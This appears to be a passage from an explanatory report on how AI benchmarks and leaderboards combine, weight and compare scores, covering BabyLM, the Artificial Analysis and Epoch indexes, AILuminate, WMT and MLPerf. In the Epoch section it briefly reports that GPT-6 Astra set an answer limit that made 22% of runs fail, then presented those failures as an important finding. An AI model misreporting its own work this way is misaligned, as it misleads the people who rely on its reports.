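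Mueller and colleagues had corrected a similar problem with ties on EWoK, the BabyLM test of world knowledge. Păpușoi and Nisioi found that the BLiMP scoring still mishandled ties in 2024 and 2025. They built a dummy model that always gives both sentences the same score, and the 2025 scoring program gave it 100%. Neural models rarely produce exact ties, so the fault probably has little effect on the competition's results. But it can make baselines look far too strong if nobody checks how the program handles unusual output.

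### The same model on different text

Păpușoi and Nisioi also trained GPT-BERT on two corpora of 10 million words. One was the standard BabyLM corpus. The other was BabyCosmoFine, the 2024 winner's mixture of BabyLM, educational and synthetic text. They repeated the comparison with three tokenizers, which are programs that split text into the units a model reads:

| Tokenizer | BLiMP, standard | BLiMP, BabyCosmoFine | Supplement, standard | Supplement, BabyCosmoFine |
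|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 79.4 | 79.1 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Unigram | 79.6 | 80.1 | 63.3 | 71.5 |
| SuperBPE | 78.7 | 80.3 | 58.8 | 69.2 |

Changing the text raised scores by an average of 10 points on the BLiMP supplement, which covers questions and dialogue, but by only 0.6 points on BLiMP itself. A plain average of the two tests would show a gain of about 5 points, which is far from the gain on either test.

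Păpușoi and Nisioi attribute the gain to better coverage of dialogue and questions. More dialogue is an unlikely explanation, because about half of the standard corpus is conversations and subtitles, and BabyCosmoFine takes only a third of its text from BabyLM. The synthetic and educational text may contain more well-formed questions, but the experiment does not separate the two sources. The table also omits variation between random seeds, so the small differences on BLiMP may be noise.

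More text does not necessarily help simple models. The n-gram models scored about 3 to 4 points higher on BLiMP when trained on 10 million words than when trained on 100 million, although both corpora have the same mixture of sources. A gap of that size between two new models could therefore come from differences in their training text alone.

A new way of choosing training text needs a matched control, as a French entry to BabyLM 2026 illustrates. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) gave extra weight to sentences containing French words with surviving relatives in Haitian Creole, on the theory that such words are especially useful for communication. They did not train a matching model without the weighting, and another control suggested that any benefit was no larger than the noise between training runs, so they present the idea as exploratory.

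Their model scored 86.0% on a grammar test written for Quebec French, while the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard in May was 80.75%. The languages, training texts and test sentences all differ, so this comparison cannot show that French is easier to learn or that their training method is better.

### How much tuning is fair

Retuning studies have to decide how much tuning each method gets, and that decision can determine the winner. Here is an invented example with the best accuracy that each method reaches after a given number of tuning runs:

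| | 1 run | 30 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 78 | 80 | 81 |
| Method Q | 65 | 79 | 84 |

P is the better choice for someone who can do 30 runs, and Q for someone who can do 1,000. A study that tunes both methods as far as possible will report that Q is 3 points better, but not that P is much easier to use.

Giving every method the same number of runs still favours methods with few hyperparameters. Thirty-five runs can cover one or two hyperparameters thoroughly, but trying every combination of just two values for each of six hyperparameters would take 64 runs.

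Melis and colleagues used about 1,500 runs to tune a four-layer LSTM. Most settings near the best ones gave a perplexity within 3.0 points of the best, but the LSTM's lead over NAS on Penn Treebank was only 1.4 points. With less precise tuning, either model could have come first. Melis and colleagues want papers to report how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters, and to identify models that work well only within a narrow range of settings.

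The optimizer study gives some evidence that Muon's ease of tuning is a real advantage. When the model size or the amount of training text changed, AdamW needed new values for four hyperparameters, including batch size (the amount of text processed at each step). Muon needed a new value only for the learning rate. Retuning fewer hyperparameters could save many training runs, and the 1.1× speedup doesn't include that saving.

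Careful studies can disagree about which optimizer is best. Semenov and colleagues found that Muon lost to two variants of AdamW, including Mars, which Muon beat in a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the difference. Their experiments used at least 400,000 tokens per step, while the most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used at most 100,000. Small batches make each step noisier, which favours methods designed to reduce noise. Each result may be right for people with similar hardware.

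One way to deal with unequal tuning is to give more tuning to the side expected to lose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this by choosing the best of five learning rates for the newer models while leaving the older ones at their original settings. The gap on MMLU after fine-tuning only moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain why the newer models' lead disappeared.

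A similar question arises with task data. Some users will never fine-tune the model they choose, so a model that already handles multiple-choice questions well is more useful to them than one that could learn to. Zhang and colleagues recommend the ordinary scores for judging whether a model is ready to use, and the scores after equal fine-tuning for choosing a model to adapt.

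## What public leaderboards and surveys of papers show

Few people who choose a model can retune or retrain the candidates. Most rely on public leaderboards, whose operators have already decided which subtasks to include, how much each one counts and the rules for submissions.

### From GLUE to the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2018, GLUE gave its nine subtasks equal weight, first averaging the metrics within any subtask that had two, such as accuracy and F1. When Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced a successor in *SuperGLUE*, the best GLUE score was 88.4, already above the estimated human score of 87.1. They replaced most of the subtasks with harder ones. Their best baseline scored 71.5 on the new set, and people scored 89.8. They kept the equal weights because they had no fair criterion for choosing others.

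In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a Stanford University project, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core test scenarios and found that the average model had previously been evaluated on only 17.9% of them. They tested 30 models on nearly all of the scenarios and ranked them by mean win rate. This avoids averaging unlike metrics, but adding a model to the comparison can change the others' win rates even though their answers stay the same. A win rate of 90% doesn't show whether a model answers most questions correctly.

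HELM Capabilities, a 2025 leaderboard from the same project, uses the mean score over five scenarios instead. One of the five is a set of chat tasks rated from 1 to 10, and the organisers rescaled those ratings to the 0-to-1 range of the other four. A model's mean score no longer depends on which other models are in the table, though the rescaling does affect it.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for openly available models from 2023 to 2025, at first averaged raw scores. In 2024 it switched to harder benchmarks and began correcting for chance with the formula given earlier. A raw score of 40% became 20 on GPQA, which has four options per question, and 33 on MMLU Pro, which has ten. Where the parts of a benchmark had different numbers of options, the leaderboard corrected each part separately.

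It also replaced any score below chance with zero. A model that guesses at random sometimes scores a little above chance and sometimes a little below. Replacing only the below-chance scores made its expected score slightly higher than zero, most noticeably on small subtasks.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The company Artificial Analysis tests models from many developers and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

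| | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks or questions | Highest score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | 91 | 1812 Elo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| | AutomationBench-AA (work across business apps) | 5% | 657 | 78%, Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | 33%, Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 46%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
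| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 67%, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 63%, GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | 72%, GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | 3,000 | 48 net, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total, 58, although it led only three of the nine evaluations. Five other models led the remaining six. A composite of the best result on each evaluation would score about 62, so sending every task to the right model would gain roughly 4 points over the best single model.

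A total can also hide very uneven results. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, but its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

Elo is a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess, and it has no natural zero or maximum. According to Artificial Analysis, the index converts the AA-Briefcase rating like this, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits:

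rescaled score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A lead of 100 Elo, which usually means winning about 64% of comparisons, becomes 5 points on this evaluation and 0.75 points on the index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would count twice as much, so the choice of 2,000 works like a second weight. The fixed limits keep new entrants from changing the scale, which can happen under ordinary min-max normalisation. The company also freezes a model's rating when the model enters the index. As Raschka notes, the published rating can change afterwards, so the official total may differ slightly from the average of the displayed category scores.

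In some of the index's evaluations, a single failure can reduce the score for a whole attempt to zero. On FrontierCode, an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero, however good the rest is. AutomationBench-AA gives zero for a task if the model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. GDP.pdf counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion for the task. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, so a model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would pass only about a third of its attempts. But the index takes an ordinary weighted mean of the evaluations' scores, so a model can still make up for failed coding tasks by answering factual questions correctly.

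The two coding and two science evaluations make up half of the index but have only 308 tasks between them. If we treat those tasks as samples from larger pools, they could give a model's total a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. Differences between models are less noisy because all models attempt the same tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra at launch is still weak evidence that it would do better on new tasks.

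### When the components change

The index has changed several times in 2026, and the scores of existing models have changed with it:

| | Version 4.1.1 | End of September | Version 5.0, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 53 | 50 |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, its page on that model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a tie between the two models at the end of September. Four weeks later they were 7 points apart. Version 5 changed or dropped every evaluation in version 4.1.1, so the 61 and the 57 are results on different tests with the same name.

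Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test from its index in version 4.2, released in September, because the leading models had come close to the maximum score. It also gave more weight to tests with secret questions because developers cannot prepare for them as easily. The company had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable while several large models came out. A stable index makes it easier to compare models over time, but it gradually stops separating the best ones. In version 5, the company introduced a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one scale.

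Removing easy questions also changes the effective weights. The hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 of 70 physics problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both solve all 30 omitted problems, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. Using the smaller set therefore widens the gap from about 6 points to 11. This has the same effect on the ranking as raising the weight of the full set from 10% to 17.5%.

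The largest change was that open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, fell further behind the leader. The best of them had been 3 points behind. In version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, at 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models whose weights were already available scored 32, so the gap was 12 or 26 points depending on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as open.

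We calculate that four benchmarks account for most of the 12-point gap. Kimi trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 on HLE-Diamond and 16 on CritPt, which add up to about 8.5 index points after weighting. FrontierCode contributes at least 2.7 more, because no open-weights model scored above 28% there. Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode, both new to the index, together account for more than half of the gap.

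The published scores don't show whether open-weights models did worse on secret questions because their developers had tuned them to public tests. The company found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public, but both tests are new versions or recent releases, so models may have had little chance to train on them. Kimi ranked first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks are also public. Kimi might be worse at scientific work or less prepared for these particular formats, and it would take an experiment such as equal fine-tuning to tell which.

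### Guessing rates behind a high rank

The AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge lets a model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. The net score appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, since that formula matches the published figures to within rounding.

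Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) has enough figures to reconstruct three models' results. The shares of wrong answers and the index points here are recalculations, as is the share of correct answers for Claude Opus 5.5:

| | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 10.3 |
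| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 9.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers, but also about eight times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score is higher than Argon's, yet Argon earns more index points from the same test. This is because the index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%, and doesn't use the net score.

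That 5% probably decided first place in late October, when Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 59 to 58. Gemini's lower hallucination rate gave it an advantage of 39 × 0.05, or about 2 points, so Opus would have been about a point ahead without this component. The two would have tied if the component's weight had been around 2.5%. These figures are approximate because the published totals are whole numbers.

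A high hallucination rate can therefore keep a model out of first place in a close race, but a strong model can still rank highly with one. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came second with a hallucination rate of 59%. Lowering that rate to Argon's 4% would add less than 3 points to Astra's total of about 62.

The 59% applies only to questions that the model didn't get right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so it must have answered at least about 65% of the questions correctly and been wrong on at most about a fifth of the whole test. A model with 20% accuracy and the same rate would be wrong on 47% of the questions. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, so a user also needs the accuracy to work out the chance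 that a given answer is false.

The overall index does not show some other changes in the same release. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor overall but did not improve on the company's separate Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, gained 2 points overall and lost 3 on coding. The coding loss came mainly from a 14-point drop on a test of questions about code, where the model left out key facts more often.

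Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for six professional fields, built largely from the same evaluations but with different weights. The non-hallucination rate has a weight of 15% in the legal and finance indexes, 10% in healthcare and 5% in strategy and operations. It is not part of the engineering and economics indexes. Carbon's 39-point advantage over Opus on this measure is worth 2 points in the main index and would be worth nearly 6 in the legal one.

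The company sets these weights by how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. Frequency is a sensible guide only when all mistakes are about equally harmful. An invented drug dose may be rare but do serious harm, so someone in healthcare might reasonably want a higher weight than 10%, or a maximum acceptable rate of such errors that no other strength can offset.

### Epoch's index and Epoch's own work

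The research group Epoch AI has an index with no fixed weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *a*_b, and chooses the values that best fit all the available scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the fit places easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. The method also handles nearly solved benchmarks better than a plain average does, because the formula accounts for scores rising more slowly near the top. A small increase in capability raises a model's expected score only about a fifth as much at 95% as at 50%.

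Epoch's overall score assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every benchmark, but Epoch's own breakdown by field shows that this is only roughly true. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record.

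Scores on such an index can also change as results come in. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 instead of 164. The method estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change the estimates for others. A two-point difference between pages with different dates may therefore mean nothing.

Epoch has compared its index with six models' performance on 11 tasks from its researchers' own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee.

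The models averaged 65%, but every output would have needed revision or been unusable, so the average did not measure how much of the work they could do. The criteria they met may also have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The rest of that report might still earn credit under a rubric, but a reader who trusted the report would be misled.

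In November, Epoch tested the next versions. Hong found that none of the six models, including the two that top the index, met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Hong and colleagues suggest that high benchmark scores don't carry over to work partly because benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. The models did worse on Epoch's open-ended tasks, which call for judgment. But Epoch's 11 tasks are too few to rank closely matched models. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task, the mean difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The tasks also come from one employer with its own house style, so the models might rank differently on another employer's tasks.

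Epoch also removes tasks from its work test as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks makes the test more informative about what models still can't do, but the average then doesn't reflect the progress that led to their removal.

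### Hazard grades in AILuminate

Subtask results matter more in a safety benchmark, because refusing to help with hate speech does not make up for giving instructions for a weapon. AILuminate, from the MLCommons consortium, reports an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and privacy.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) grades systems on a five-level scale. A system earns the highest grade, "Excellent", if it responds unsafely to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The other four grades compare its rate of unsafe responses with that of a baseline made from openly available models of modest size. A system is "Very Good" if its rate is less than half the baseline's, "Good" up to 1.5 times, "Fair" up to three times and "Poor" above that.

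Suppose the baseline gives unsafe responses to 2% of prompts in every category, and a new system does so for 0.9% overall. The system's overall grade is "Very Good". But if all 12 categories have the same number of prompts and all of the system's unsafe responses concern self-harm, its rate in that category is 10.8%, more than five times the baseline's, and its grade there is "Poor". The full report shows that grade, but a reader who sees only the overall grade in an advertisement will miss it.

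Grades relative to a baseline can't be compared directly across hazards. If the baseline fails on 6% of prompts about one hazard and 1% of prompts about another, a system that fails on 2% of each is graded "Very Good" on the first and "Fair" on the second. Publishing the underlying percentages would let readers distinguish a safe system from one that is only safer than a weak baseline.

### Divisions in WMT and MLPerf

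The Artificial Analysis index puts all models in one ranking, although they use very different amounts of computing. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at about an eighth of the cost of Opus at its highest setting. The company reports cost beside the score and leaves the comparison to readers. Competitions with tracks try to build such comparisons into their rules, but they differ in what they hold equal.

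In WMT's yearly machine translation contest, the constrained track traditionally limited teams to a common set of training data. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes three categories of system. Constrained systems could use only listed data and pretrained models, open systems could use anything with openly available weights, and closed systems had no such limits. In 2025 the organisers replaced the lists with the rules on openness and size described earlier.

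The 2025 rule limits the size of constrained systems and makes them easier for others to rebuild, but one team may still train on far more public text than another or start from a better public model. A win in the constrained track is therefore weaker evidence about a team's method than it was under the earlier, stricter rule. Under that rule, however, fewer teams could have entered with the large pretrained models that most people now use for translation.

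WMT lists constrained and unconstrained systems in the same table for each language pair and shades the unconstrained rows. Readers can see how far the best constrained system is behind the best system overall, but the gap combines differences in data, size and method. For many commercial systems, nobody outside the company knows which of these matters most.

MLPerf, another MLCommons project, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It aims to compare hardware and software, so its closed division fixes the model. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that closed entries must use a reference program's model, data preparation and training method, and are scored by the time they take to reach a set quality. Entrants can adjust only certain hyperparameters. In the open division, they can change the model or training method but must still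 use the same data and reach a required quality.

"Closed" thus has almost opposite meanings in the two competitions. A closed system at WMT could use anything its makers liked, while a closed entry in MLPerf has the least freedom. MLPerf publishes its open and closed divisions separately, and its rules require anyone who compares an open result with a closed one to state why the open one would not have qualified for the closed division.

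MLPerf's training benchmark also lets entrants adopt a competitor's hyperparameters and rerun their systems during the review period after submission. This unusual rule reduces the advantage of companies with more staff to search for good settings. MLPerf also repeats each training run several times, drops the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest, which prevents anyone from reporting one lucky run.

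MLPerf publishes no overall score. Mattson and colleagues explain that users care about different tasks, so no set of weights would suit everyone, and that some systems are built for only some of the tasks. Leaving out an overall score works partly because buyers of computer hardware often know what they will run on it. Someone choosing a general-purpose chatbot is less sure what they will use it for, and would find nine separate rankings harder to use.

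### Search results that did not add up

The leaderboards show what their operators report, but most baselines appear in papers. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveyed a decade of research on document search. It covered papers from two leading conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008, that reported results on collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Many teams had run their systems on the same documents and queries at TREC, and the original results were still available.

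This gave Armstrong and colleagues a fixed standard that the experimenters had not chosen. For each experiment, Armstrong and colleagues compared the scores of the baseline and the improved system with the original TREC results. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant. But the baselines often scored below the median original TREC system, and only a handful of the improved systems beat the best original automatic system. The study found little evidence that search had improved over the period.

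Suppose the median TREC system scored 0.25 several years ago and the best scored 0.30. A new paper raises a baseline from 0.22 to 0.25 and reports a gain of 14%. The gain may be real, but the new system only matches the old median. If ten papers each add a different technique to the same weak baseline, their gains may all come from fixing the same fault, in which case applying all ten to a good system would achieve little.

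A significance test can show that the difference from the baseline is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't check whether the baseline was well chosen.

Ten years later, Wei Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) repeated the survey for one TREC collection in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They again found no upward trend in the published scores, and the best result was about a decade old. They also added five recent neural models to a strong baseline, and one of the five improved it significantly.

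The surveys don't establish why the baselines were weak, because a count of published scores is consistent with several explanations. Authors may have preferred comparisons they would win. They may also have lacked the code for the best TREC systems, which often combined many techniques, or wanted to study one idea in a simple system where its effect was easy to see. Publication bias probably contributed too, since a method that fails to beat its baseline is less likely to appear at a conference. Nearly every published paper could therefore report progress even if the field as a whole made none. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

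The finding is also limited to old TREC collections. The search engines people used relied on links, clicks and other information that those collections lack, so they could have kept improving while the trend on the collections stayed flat.

### What 445 benchmarks report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 expert reviewers coded each paper using the same questions, which covered how it defined the ability it claimed to measure, where its test items came from, how it scored answers and how it compared models.

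Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks surveyed used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Just over half presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is named after. Many defined that ability in a way experts dispute, as with "reasoning" or "harmlessness".

About a quarter of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used items chosen mainly because they were easy to obtain. Their example is mathematics problems from an exam that forbids calculators. These problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score may not carry over to problems with harder numbers. A subtask column labelled "mathematics" would not show this limitation.

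The 16% figure covers only what was reported, so the rankings in the other 84% may still be correct. A difference of 30 points on 5,000 items is real whether or not anyone tests it. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own websites, where reporting habits may be better or worse. To estimate how many rankings would change, someone would have to obtain the item-level answers and run the missing tests. Finding out whether a rule requiring such tests improves research would mean comparing conferences or years with and without the rule, and even then other changes at the same time could explain the difference.

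Smaller audits continued in 2026, including Epoch's reviews of individual benchmarks. In the October round, Mantell and Stewart rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". They could not reach a verdict on four others because the benchmarks' makers had published too little information, a problem readers can't fix by weighting the scores differently. The reviewers chose these eight benchmarks themselves, so the results don't show how common flaws are in general.
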